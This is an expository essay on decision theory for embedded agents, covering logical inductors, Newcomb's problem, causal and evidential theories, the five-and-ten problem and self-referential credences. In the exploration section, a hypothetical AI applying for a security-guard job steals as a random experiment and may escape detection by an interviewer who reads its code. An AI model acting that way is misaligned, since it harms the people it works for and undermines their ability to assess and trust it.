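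Suppose an agent always charges 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if 1 + 1 = 2, and a trader buys one ticket a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the proof appears. After that, every ticket is certain to be worth $1, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day forever, and the agent is not a logical inductor.

We value the tickets in open worlds, rather than simply paying them out when a proof appears. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out on proofs would only predict which sentences are provable. If nobody could prove or refute a sentence, tickets on it and on its negation would both be worthless. In each open world, exactly one of the two tickets is worth $1, so their prices should add up to $1.

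Garrabrant and colleagues construct a program that is a logical inductor and prove several results about how any logical inductor behaves in the long run. The price of every sentence settles, because if it kept swinging between, say, 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with every theorem at $1 and every contradiction at $0. They also satisfy the weaker axioms of Mercier and colleagues, so the agent can approach satisfying those axioms, but no program can calculate the limiting prices.

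Logical inductors also learn patterns before the proofs are found. If a fast program generates a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if its proof isn't found until much later. For a series of digits of π that no efficient method can predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. In the long run, the agent treats such digits as the walker did, and no trader can make unlimited profits from its ignorance.

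None of this guarantees that the prices are reasonable on any particular day. There is no general limit on how long they take to become reasonable, and changing them on finitely many days can't stop an agent from being a logical inductor. A logical inductor could price a sentence and its negation at 90 cents each for the first billion days. A trader could also make a sure profit of a million dollars from it, as long as the trader's profits eventually stopped growing. An observer therefore can't tell from any finite record of prices whether an agent is a logical inductor.

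Logical inductors also have a limited ability to generalize. Ideally, as an agent checked more and more cases of a true claim about all numbers, its confidence in the claim would approach certainty. But no computable method can always achieve this and also have coherent beliefs in the limit, so logical inductors sometimes fail to do so.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't select which questions to work on, so it may process sentences that don't matter to any decision. It also needs more computing power every day. The controller, with its fixed memory, could run it for only a limited number of days, and the guarantees don't cover any of those days.

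## Checking whether the state of the world depends on the act

Savage's theorem may not apply to an agent even if it has unlimited memory and time. Savage calculates the value of every act from a single set of credences in the states, so the probability of each state must not depend on which act the agent chooses.

*Representing Suppositional Decision Theories with Sets of Desirable Gambles* (Blackwell, 2023) retells an example of Joyce's in which the state of the world depends on the act. A driver parks in a rough neighbourhood, and a man offers to "protect" her car for $10. She has heard that people who refuse come back to a smashed windshield, which costs $400 to replace.

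| | Windshield smashed | Windshield intact |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$410 | −$10 |
| Refuse | −$400 | $0 |

Refusing is $10 better in both columns, so it has the higher expected value whatever her credence in "smashed". Savage's second and third postulates together require her to prefer an act that is better in every state, so if she sensibly pays, an observer using this table will conclude that she violates Savage's postulates. The mistake is in the table, because whether the windshield is smashed depends on whether she pays.

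None of Savage's postulates excludes such a table. He assumes independence earlier, when he defines an act as a function from states to consequences, which leaves no room for an act to make one state likelier than another. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, treats independence as a condition on how we describe the decision, so the states must be both causally and probabilistically independent of the act. This condition is easy to break by accident. Someone who buys health insurance may take less care of her health, so "good health" and "poor health" can't serve as the states in her decision.

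A preference for an act that is worse in every column suggests that the state depends on the act, but the absence of such a preference does little to show that the state is independent. The manager choosing between contracts satisfied every postulate while believing that her choice affected profits.

An embedded agent's acts can also be evidence about states they don't influence. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) models an environment with a hidden state that contains facts about the agent and influences what the agent does. In one of the paper's examples, a parasite makes people fond of cats. Petting a kitten is evidence of having the parasite but doesn't cause the infection.

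### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if they predicted you would take it alone. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

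| | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes dominates, because it yields $1,000 more whatever the prediction was. If we instead use credences conditional on each act, taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

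Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already in the opaque one. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. The two theories disagree whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, since taking one box then has the higher conditional expectation.

With this table, Savage's theorem can't represent a one-boxer, because she prefers a dominated act. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the chances in each gamble as given, so somebody must first decide whether "take one box" counts as a 99% chance of a million. Jeffrey's theory, Cox's theorem and Joyce's accuracy argument don't require states to be independent of acts.

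### Choosing states that don't depend on the act

We could try to restore independence by dividing up the possibilities differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives this alternative table:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates now. The agent's credence in "right" is 0.99 whichever act she chooses, so Savage's formula gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, and the one-boxer no longer violates his postulates. But these states depend causally on the act. If the predictor foresaw one box, taking one box makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong. The states in the first table are causally but not probabilistically independent of the act, while those in the second are probabilistically but not causally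 independent of it. The act that Savage's formula recommends therefore depends on which table is used.

The new states don't make Savage's set of acts any more realistic. Both tables have two states and four possible amounts, so the set contains 16 acts for each table. One of these acts yields $1,001,000 in both states. In the second table, this would require the agent to find the million after taking both boxes, even though the predictor had correctly predicted that she would take both.

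A more general method is to define the states in terms of the acts. In *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, Schipper (2016) defines a state as a function that assigns an outcome to every act, so each state specifies what would happen if the agent took each act. The driver then has four states, and we can give her plausible credences in them.

| State | Credence | Pay | Refuse |
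|---|---|---|---|
| Smashed only if she refuses | 0.90 | −$10 | −$400 |
| Intact either way | 0.06 | −$10 | $0 |
| Smashed either way | 0.04 | −$410 | −$400 |
| Smashed only if she pays | 0 | −$410 | $0 |

The expected value is −$26 if she pays and −$376 if she refuses, so she should pay. David Lewis's version of causal decision theory uses states much like these, which he called dependency hypotheses.

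The drawback is a larger and stranger set of acts. Even if we count only "smashed" and "intact" as outcomes, there are 16 functions from the four states to outcomes, and Savage's agent must rank them all. Schipper shows that only four of the 16 are coherent in a problem of this size. The constant act "intact", for example, is incoherent because it keeps the windshield intact even in the state where it gets smashed whatever the agent does. With three acts and three outcomes, there are 27 states and more than seven trillion functions to rank.

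Schipper considers three remedies and finds them all unsatisfactory. We could keep only the states in which every outcome is available through some act, but this assumes without evidence that the agent gives the other states no credence. We could have her rank only the coherent acts, but then we would learn nothing from her choices about her credence in "smashed either way", since every coherent act has the same outcome there. Or we could keep the incoherent acts, but then it is unclear what we are asking her to choose between.

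Bets on these states are also hard to settle. Karni (2017) points out in *States of nature and the nature of states* that a patient who has surgery at one hospital never finds out how the same operation would have gone at another. Likewise, the driver who pays never finds out whether the man would have smashed her windshield.

In Newcomb's problem, this method produces the first table again. The million is either there or not, so the only possible states are "there whatever she does" and "missing whatever she does", and taking both boxes is better in each. We could make the one-boxer fit Savage's theorem by adding a state in which the million is there only if she takes one box. With a credence of 0.98 in that state and 0.01 in each of the others, the expected values are again $990,000 and $11,000. But this assumes she believes her choice affects whether the million is there, and most one-boxers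 don't believe that.

The philosopher Ellery Eells kept the original states and gave the agent more knowledge of herself. He reasoned that whatever the predictor detected can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows them, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so evidential decision theory also recommends taking both boxes. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, models this as gradual deliberation and finds that the two theories agree more often than critics had thought, though not always. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they may still disagree if the predictor knows more than the agent does about how she decides. This could easily happen when the agent is a program whose designers can read its code.

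### Joyce's theorem and two kinds of supposition

*A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (Joyce 1999) starts from an agent's beliefs and preferences under a supposition, such as that she takes one box, and doesn't try to restore independence. She can suppose this in two ways, by asking what is true if she in fact takes one box or what would be true if she were to take one box.

| | Credence now | If she takes one box | If she were to take one box |
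|---|---|---|---|
| One box, million there | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One box, million missing | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, million there | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, million missing | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

The third column uses ordinary conditional probability, which removes the last two possibilities and rescales the others. The fourth uses Lewis's method of imaging, which moves the credence of each possibility in which she takes both boxes to the most similar one in which she takes one box. Since her choice doesn't affect the contents, the most similar possibility has the same contents, so the last row's 0.495 moves to the second row.

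Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, gives three axioms for supposition:

- Under any supposition, the agent's credences obey the probability laws.
- The supposition itself gets a credence of 1.
- The credence in X on the supposition that C is at least as high as the current credence in "C and X".

Both columns satisfy all three. In the first row, for example, the credence rises from 0.495 to 0.99 in one column and 0.5 in the other. Conditional probability also preserves the ratios between possibilities in which the supposition is true, here 99 to 1, but imaging doesn't. Joyce leaves this condition out of his axioms.

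The value of an act A is then Jeffrey's average, with credences under the supposition in place of ordinary ones:

V(A) = the sum, over all possibilities w, of P(w on the supposition that A) × des(w).

With conditional probability, this gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. With imaging, it gives $500,000 and $501,000. With either kind of supposition, the values no longer depend on whether the table divides the possibilities by what the prediction was or by whether it was right.

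The theorem is modelled on Bolker's. According to Joyce, an agent's preferences under each supposition should satisfy the Jeffrey and Bolker axioms, and her comparisons of likelihood should satisfy de Finetti's conditions and a continuity condition. Further axioms connect her preference ranking to her likelihood ranking. One requires her comparisons of likelihood to agree with the test that used the mislaid $20 note. Together, the two rankings determine unique probabilities.

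Causal and evidential agents can both meet these conditions, because the conditions don't determine which kind of supposition to use. Joyce favours the causal kind, but he argues for it separately. An observer can therefore use his theorem to describe either agent once it is clear how the agent makes suppositions, which its choices may not reveal. The theorem also still requires infinitely many propositions. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, by Halpern and Piermont, takes a step towards using preferences to infer how an agent makes suppositions. It shows that an observer can identify an agent's causal judgements from its preferences between interventions if those preferences satisfy certain axioms.

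### A seller who predicts the buyer

Causal reasoners tend to leave Newcomb's problem with less money, but they can reply that the predictor gave them worse options. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) looks for a case in which a causal reasoner loses money even though she could walk away. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. Both think the prediction is 75% likely to be right.

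Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's credences that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 contains $3 with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. A causal reasoner treats the contents as settled, so she expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from that box. But whichever box she buys contains money only 25% of the time, so she loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average. An evidential reasoner buys nothing because she expects this loss if she buys either box.

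The seller can profit even if her predictions are much less accurate. If she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3, the buyer expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average.

So far the buyer loses only on average, since she gains $2 when the seller predicts her choice wrongly. To make the loss certain, Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier offer. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that she will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so she pays. She could have kept her 20 cents by refusing both offers.

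One reply is that the buyer could make herself unpredictable. If she chooses a box by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict, she has at least an even chance of finding $3. But a causal reasoner never strictly prefers tossing the coin to buying the box that looks better, and the seller could empty both boxes on seeing the buyer take out a coin. If the buyer is a deterministic program, a seller who has its source code and enough time to run it can predict its choice.

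In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that the buyer should use her credences at the time of choice, not the ones she had before deliberating. If she is about to buy box 1, she should expect it to be empty and prefer box 2, and vice versa. If she is about to buy nothing, both boxes are probably full. No choice is stable, so she should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, she makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. If the seller can foresee it, Schwarz thinks there may be no rational choice on Tuesday, and that paying 20 cents to avoid a mistake you expect to make might be reasonable. This is a good defence for a buyer the seller can't predict, but it doesn't settle which box, if any, a fully predictable program should buy.

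Another defence is that an agent can rationally choose something she knows she will regret, as Joyce (2012) argues in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, discussing earlier examples by Andy Egan. Causal theorists can also hold that a series of choices is not irrational if each choice in it is rational, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports as common. That would excuse the payment on Monday but not the average loss on Tuesday, which comes from a single choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to justify a change of view. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a causal reasoner has a reason to commit to taking one box before the prediction, while she can still influence it, and loses that reason afterwards.

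A buyer can also modify causal decision theory. If she chooses a whole plan on Monday, she will see that buying nothing is better than paying 20 cents, but this doesn't help when Tuesday's offer is the only one. She could instead have several sets of credences and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. If box 1 is probably empty according to one set and box 2 is probably empty according to another, she will buy neither, and she will still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But she then lacks the single probability function that Savage's theorem gives.

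Spohn's *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* argues that causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem. He thinks the agent's decision can come before the prediction and cause both the prediction and the act. The agent must then have been committed to one box all along, perhaps without ever having thought about it, and Spohn concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

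Ordinary Dutch books still work when the bookie can predict the agent. Someone who pays $1.20 for the two weather tickets loses 20 cents whatever anyone predicted. But coherence is no longer enough to prevent a sure loss. The box buyer's credences in the three predictions are coherent, and she maximizes expected utility by the causal formula, yet she is sure to lose money. Kemeny and Lehman proved that coherent prices prevent a Dutch book, but they assumed that a bet is worth the same whether or not the agent takes it. Here, a box that seems worth at least $1.50 before she chooses it is worth 75 cents once she has.

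The seller would profit even without knowing more than the buyer, because a third party could make the prediction and fill the boxes. So a record of sure losses is evidence of incoherent credences only if the bets didn't depend on a prediction of what the agent would do.

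## Checking whether the agent has beliefs about its own choice

The seller of the two boxes profited by predicting the buyer. A buyer who is part of the world she reasons about can also try to predict her own choice, but the theorems differ on whether she has credences about it. Savage's theorem gives her none, while Bolker's requires a credence above zero in every act that the algebra includes.

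### Bets on one's own choice

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argues that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between. He thinks these probabilities would have no use, because the agent picks the act it likes best regardless of how likely it was to pick it. He also argues that bets can't reveal them.

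Suppose the walker values taking the umbrella at 5 and leaving it at 4, and someone offers her a ticket that pays only if she leaves it. If the ticket costs 0.01 and pays 1, in the same units, buying it and leaving the umbrella is worth 4.99, so she refuses. If it costs 8 and pays 10, buying it and leaving the umbrella is worth 6, so she accepts. She accepts whenever the net gain exceeds 1, the difference in value between the two acts, so her answers don't express a credence that she will leave the umbrella. If they did, the first would put that credence at 0.01 or less and the second at 0.8 or more.

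Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, works out what follows if we treat such prices as credences anyway. Suppose the ticket pays 1 if she takes the umbrella. At any price below 1, her best option is to buy the ticket and take the umbrella, so her fair price is 1 and she must be certain that she will take it. But Levi holds that an agent can choose only between options that its firm beliefs don't rule out. She then can't choose to leave the umbrella, so she has nothing left to decide. The same would happen in every decision, so principles of rational choice would never exclude anything the agent hadn't already excluded. Levi concludes that an agent shouldn't have credences about its options while it is deciding. He allows that it could have probabilities for them that don't affect how it values bets, but he considers those useless.

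This prohibition also covers unconditional credences in anything that depends on the act, because they can imply a credence in the act itself. Suppose someone is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq. Her credence that her husband will worry is 0.9 if she goes to Iraq and 0.1 if she goes to Italy. If her overall credence that he will worry is 0.3, her credence in going to Iraq must be (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25. Spohn accepts that a decision model must leave out these unconditional credences too. Levi applies the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem, where a credence about the prediction would imply one about the choice, and he denies that the usual version is a proper decision problem.

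### Replies to Levi and Spohn

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, challenges the step from prices to beliefs. The walker's willingness to take the umbrella and buy the ticket together doesn't show what she would pay for the ticket alone. If she doubts at all that she will take the umbrella, she may hesitate to pay the full price of 1, since she could lose money and couldn't gain any. Levi replies that she has no such doubt, because she controls both parts of the package while she is deciding.

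Levi's reply suggests that her price reflects her control over the act, not how likely she thinks it is. Eriksson and Rabinowicz's *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* argues that betting rates can't be degrees of belief in cases like this. A milder case is the walker who hurries home after betting that she will arrive by six. So the problem seems to lie in using bets to measure these credences, not in having them.

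Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, adds that a rational agent needn't be certain that it will choose rationally. Even an agent that is certain of this may not yet know which option is best, and it deliberates to find out. He also notes that being certain you won't do something doesn't make you unable to do it. If a restaurant serves shots of petrol, a diner may be sure that she won't order one, but she still could.

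Credences about acts also have uses. Schwarz's undecided box buyer needs them, because she expects box 1 to be empty only to the extent that she expects to buy it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a change in such credences. The agent becomes more confident that it will choose whatever currently looks better, recalculates the values of its options, and repeats. Elliott points out that even if these credences had no use in choosing, people could still have them. People have preferences about the weather, for example, even though those preferences have no use in Savage's theory.

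The prohibition is also hard to reconcile with conditionalization. Suppose someone is 90% confident today that she will choose coffee tomorrow morning. According to Levi and Spohn, this credence should vanish when she starts to decide, and it can return, perhaps as certainty, once she has decided. Conditionalization can't produce either change. Hájek also imagines someone who knows a great deal about two people facing decisions but doesn't know which of them she is. To be sure of obeying the prohibition, she would have to avoid having credences about either person's choice.

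Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that a deliberating agent's beliefs about her acts are closely tied to the causes of those acts. The agent can therefore create evidence about what she will do that outweighs any earlier correlation, and she is free to believe what she wants about her own actions. Hájek concludes that she is better placed than onlookers to have credences about her own acts.

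*Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that much of the dispute over whether agents can have credences about a choice while deliberating about it is about words. If we define credences by something like betting behaviour, Levi and Spohn are right that agents can't have them, but a trivial extension of the model makes them wrong. The broader definition seems more useful for an embedded program, because the program can store a number for "this program will output 10" and use it in other calculations, whether or not we call that number a credence.

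### What Savage's theorem leaves out

If agents have credences about their acts, Savage's theorem can't show that all rational credences are probabilities, because it covers only credences about sets of states. Elliott points out that it also leaves out credences about outcomes. Whether the walker gets wet depends on both the weather and the walker's choice, so "I will get wet" isn't a set of states.

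Suppose an agent has credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, but 0.7 in taking the umbrella and 0.7 in leaving it. Her ranking of acts can still satisfy all of Savage's postulates, so the theorem doesn't rule out the credences about her own choice, even though they sum to more than 1. We could extend her probability function to cover her acts, but her ranking would fit these incoherent credences just as well as any coherent ones.

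Someone who uses the theorem to argue that rational credences are probabilities therefore has an incomplete argument if she allows credences about acts. If she excludes them, as Levi and Spohn do, her defense of the probability laws conflicts with conditionalization, the other standard norm for credences.

Allowing states to depend on acts doesn't help. As long as a single state is compatible with both taking and leaving the umbrella, no set of states is equivalent to taking it. If no state were compatible with both, the two acts couldn't be compared within a state. Elliott's objection therefore applies to any theorem that represents acts as functions from states to outcomes. A Dutch book doesn't easily establish the walker's credences in her own acts either, because her prices for tickets on those acts don't measure them.

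### The five-and-ten problem

Jeffrey's framework covers credences about acts, but these credences can make the value of an option undefined. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about how much money it gets.

In Jeffrey's average for taking the $10, the weight on each possible payoff is a ratio:

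P(it takes the $10 and gets that payoff) / P(it takes the $10).

If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, every weight in its expected value for taking the $10 is 0/0. The laws of probability then place no limit on what it expects from the $10, so it can consistently expect to get nothing. It compares $0 with $5 and takes the $5, which confirms its prediction. It never finds out what the $10 would have brought, so experience doesn't correct the mistake.

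A logically omniscient agent that knows its own source code must be certain of what it will choose, because the output of a deterministic program is a logical truth. An agent with limited reasoning may also work out what it will do. Someone who sees only that the agent took $5 over $10 might conclude that it prefers $5, when it actually chose the $5 because of what it expected to happen if it took the $10.

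The problem also arises for an agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities. Suppose a program is given its own code and the rule that it gets whichever amount it takes. It spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the $5 yields more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The program may find such a proof, although we would expect it not to. To see how, consider the statement P: "If the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0."

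1. Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10. In standard logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true too.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The program can prove this by going through the first three steps itself.
5. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.
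6. So P is provable, and the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and P is true. The mistake is treating "if it takes the $10, it gets $0" as information about the $10, when the statement is true only because the program doesn't take the $10.

The result depends partly on the program's rule for choosing. Another program might search for proofs of what each bill yields, starting with the shortest, and take the bill with the higher proven yield. It would take the $10 here, because there is a short proof that each bill yields its face value. But in a more complicated world, the proof of what really happens may be much longer, while a misleading proof like the one above would be barely longer. The program may then find the misleading proof first.

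### Giving the untaken option a value

An obvious remedy is never to give an act probability zero. This fits regularity, the principle that anything possible should have a probability above zero. Many philosophers accept some version of it, though Hájek doesn't. Levi notes that something with probability zero can still be possible. In an endless series of fair coin tosses, the proportion of heads could fail to approach one half, even though the probability of that is zero.

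Regularity ensures that the $10 has a defined value, but that value may not be sensible. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.001 that it will take the $10, because it would do so only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If it thinks it would then lose the bill nine times out of ten, the $10 is worth only $1 to it, so it takes the $5. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own code also cannot satisfy regularity. And a little uncertainty doesn't block the argument from Löb's theorem, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can often reason the same way about the case where it does.

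We could instead treat conditional probabilities as basic, as Hájek prefers, rather than define them as ratios. The agent can then have an expectation about the $10 even if it is certain not to take it. But expecting $0 is as coherent as expecting $10, so we need another rule to choose between them. Huttegger uses continuity in his model of deliberation. When an act has probability zero, the probabilities conditional on it change as they would if its probability were slightly above zero. A similar rule would help an agent whose expectation stays near $10 as its credence in taking the $10 shrinks, but not the agent worried about cosmic rays, whose expectation could stay at $1 however small that credence gets.

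Lewis's imaging, which Joyce's theorem allows, also gives a value to acts the agent doesn't take. In the most similar possibility in which the agent takes the $10, it presumably gets $10. But if the agent is a deterministic program that outputs 5, there is no consistent possibility in which the same program outputs 10 in the same situation. *Embedded Agency* notes that most accounts of counterfactual reasoning don't cover logically impossible cases like this.

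The remaining remedy is for the agent to try every option occasionally, which computer scientists call epsilon-exploration. If it faces similar choices often enough, it will learn that the $10 bill is worth $10. The agent mustn't be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One way to ensure this is to make the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

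An agent that explores by taking the $5 in 1% of cases loses 5 cents per choice on average, and its behaviour no longer fits a fixed preference for more money. It can also learn the wrong lesson, because a rare deviation may have different effects from a deliberate policy. *Embedded Agency* imagines an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. If the applicant steals only as a random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may excuse it as a one-off. The experiment then makes stealing look profitable, even though the applicant wouldn't get the job if it stole as a matter of policy.

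### Predicting actions and observations together

AIXI predicts its observations but takes its actions as given. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant called joint AIXI, which predicts its actions and observations as a single sequence. Joint AIXI uses a universal predictor, a weighted mixture of all the hypotheses whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. A hypothesis gains weight when it predicts the next item in the sequence better than the others do.

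Because the sequence includes actions, the agent's own behaviour affects its beliefs about the environment. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and the first gives the agent's next action a probability of 0.9 while the second gives it 0.3. Once the agent takes that action, the first hypothesis has three times the weight of the second, even before the agent observes any result. Wyeth and Hutter compare this to evidential decision theory.

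Wyeth and Hutter's main negative result concerns a simple environment in which the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same number as its reward. They prove that for some endless series of actions, the joint predictor never converges on this rule. The probability it assigns to the correct next reward keeps falling short of 1 by at least some fixed amount, and the probability it assigns to the whole series of correct rewards shrinks to zero. With AIXI's usual predictor, the probability of the correct series stays above some fixed positive number, however long the series gets.

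This happens because the universal predictor assigns some probability to the sequence ending. If we rescale its predictions so that the probabilities of the possible next items add up to 1, the result is much better. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in any deterministic environment covered by their framework that keeps producing observations, the rescaled probability of the correct next observation approaches 1, whatever actions the agent takes. They think this result probably doesn't extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

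They also describe a predictor that uses the same joint hypotheses but reweights them only by how well they predicted observations. Up to a constant factor, it gives any series of observations at least as much probability as the unscaled joint predictor or AIXI's usual predictor does.

The negative result doesn't show that joint AIXI would fail in practice, because the proof uses actions chosen by an adversary, which no program could compute and joint AIXI might never produce. Wyeth and Hutter analyse the worst case because AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses don't include its own behaviour. Versions of AIXI that use reflective oracles avoid this mismatch.

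The positive result covers only observations that follow the actions the agent actually takes. An agent that always takes the $5 could learn to predict its payoff almost perfectly and still expect to get nothing if it took the $10.

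## Checking whether a belief affects its own truth

An agent that is certain it will take the $5 bill may take it because of that certainty, which makes its prediction true. A belief can also affect its own truth without going through a choice. For example, an insomniac's confidence that she will sleep can affect whether she does. The Dutch book and accuracy arguments both assume that none of the agent's beliefs affect their own truth.

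### A sentence that no credence fits

Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, gives the example of Alice, whose insecure boss can tell how confident she is and will promote her if and only if her credence that she will be promoted is below 1/2. If her credence is 0.3, she will be promoted, and a credence of 1 would have been accurate, whereas if it is 0.7, she won't be, and a credence of 0 would have been accurate.

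The same thing happens with a sentence S that means "my credence in S is below 1/2". Campbell-Moore calls it a probabilistic liar, after the liar sentence "this sentence is not true". The ordinary liar leads to a contradiction whether we call it true or false. S doesn't, because the agent's credence in S determines whether it is true. But that credence undermines itself, since a value below 1/2 makes S true and any other value makes it false.

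Banning S from the agent's language wouldn't help much. Alice's problem involves no unusual sentence, and any language that can express elementary arithmetic contains sentences that refer to themselves.

S also limits what an agent can know about itself. Suppose an agent has coherent credences, understands S and knows exactly what its credences are. If its credence in S is 0.3, it is certain that this credence is below 1/2, so its credence in S must be 1. Every other credence in S leads to a similar contradiction. An agent with exact self-knowledge therefore can't have coherent credences about S. If a theorem's axioms guarantee coherence, this agent violates at least one of them. An agent that is less sure of its own credences can still obey the axioms, for example with a credence of 1/2 in S and 1/2 in not-S.

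### When incoherent credences are more accurate

In 2013 the philosopher Michael Caie argued that we should score credences in S only in the world that would be actual if the agent had them. This table shows the total squared error for four pairs of credences scored this way.

| Credence in S | Credence in not-S | S is | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | true | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
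| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | false | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

A coherent agent with credence x in S has an error of 2(1 − x)² if x is below 1/2 and 2x² otherwise, so its error is at least 0.50. The incoherent pair in the last row has an error of 0.25, the lowest possible for any pair of credences between 0 and 1.

This is consistent with Joyce's theorem, which implies that some coherent pair is more accurate than the last row whether S is true or false. The nearest coherent pair is 1/4 and 3/4. Its error is 0.125 instead of 0.25 if S is false, and 1.125 instead of 1.25 if S is true. But an agent that moved its credence in S from 1/2 to 1/4 would make S true, so its error would rise from 0.25 to 1.125. Accuracy dominance gives an agent a reason to change its credences only if the change doesn't affect what is true.

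The Dutch book argument relies on the same premise. If an agent's credence in S is 1/2 or more, it will pay at least 50 cents for a $1 ticket on S, and the ticket will lose. If its credence is lower, it will sell such a ticket for less than 50 cents and have to pay out $1, so it loses at least 50 cents either way. Kemeny and Lehman's proof that coherent prices prevent a sure loss doesn't rule this out, because it averages over worlds where S is true and worlds where S is false, and an agent with a credence of 1/2 in S can only be in a world where S is false.

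By Briggs's test, this Dutch book doesn't expose incoherence, because a ticket bought for 50 cents would have paid out in a world where the agent's credence was lower. That seems right, since the loss shows only that the agent is in a poor position to bet on S.

Campbell-Moore accepts Caie's calculation but rejects the rule that agents should minimize their error in this way, because the rule has stranger consequences than incoherence:

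- It can require different credences in sentences that are obviously equivalent. For the pair S and "S or 1 = 2", the best credences are 1/2 and 0.
- It can favour negative credences. For the sentence "my credence in this sentence is above −1/4 and below 1/2", a credence of −1/4 makes the sentence false and has a squared error of 1/16. No credence between 0 and 1 has an error below 1/4.
- Its advice depends on the measure of inaccuracy. Take the sentence "my credence in this sentence is at most 0.5, or it is at most 0.6 and my credence in the negation is at least 0.2". Squared error favours credences of 0.6 in the sentence and 0.2 in its negation, but plain distance favours 0.5 and 0.

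Plain distance isn't strictly proper, but Campbell-Moore shows that many other pairs of measures conflict in the same way. Plain distance also equals the agent's total loss on $1 bets, one on each sentence, when the bookie chooses the winning side. So in the last example, an agent that minimizes its squared error doesn't minimize its betting losses. For ordinary propositions, the accuracy and Dutch book arguments both support coherent credences, but here they support different incoherent ones.

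### Buying accuracy with a false belief

A belief can also affect the truth of other propositions. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the example of Emily, who can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read Emily's mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a 1 − x/2 chance of coming out to play.

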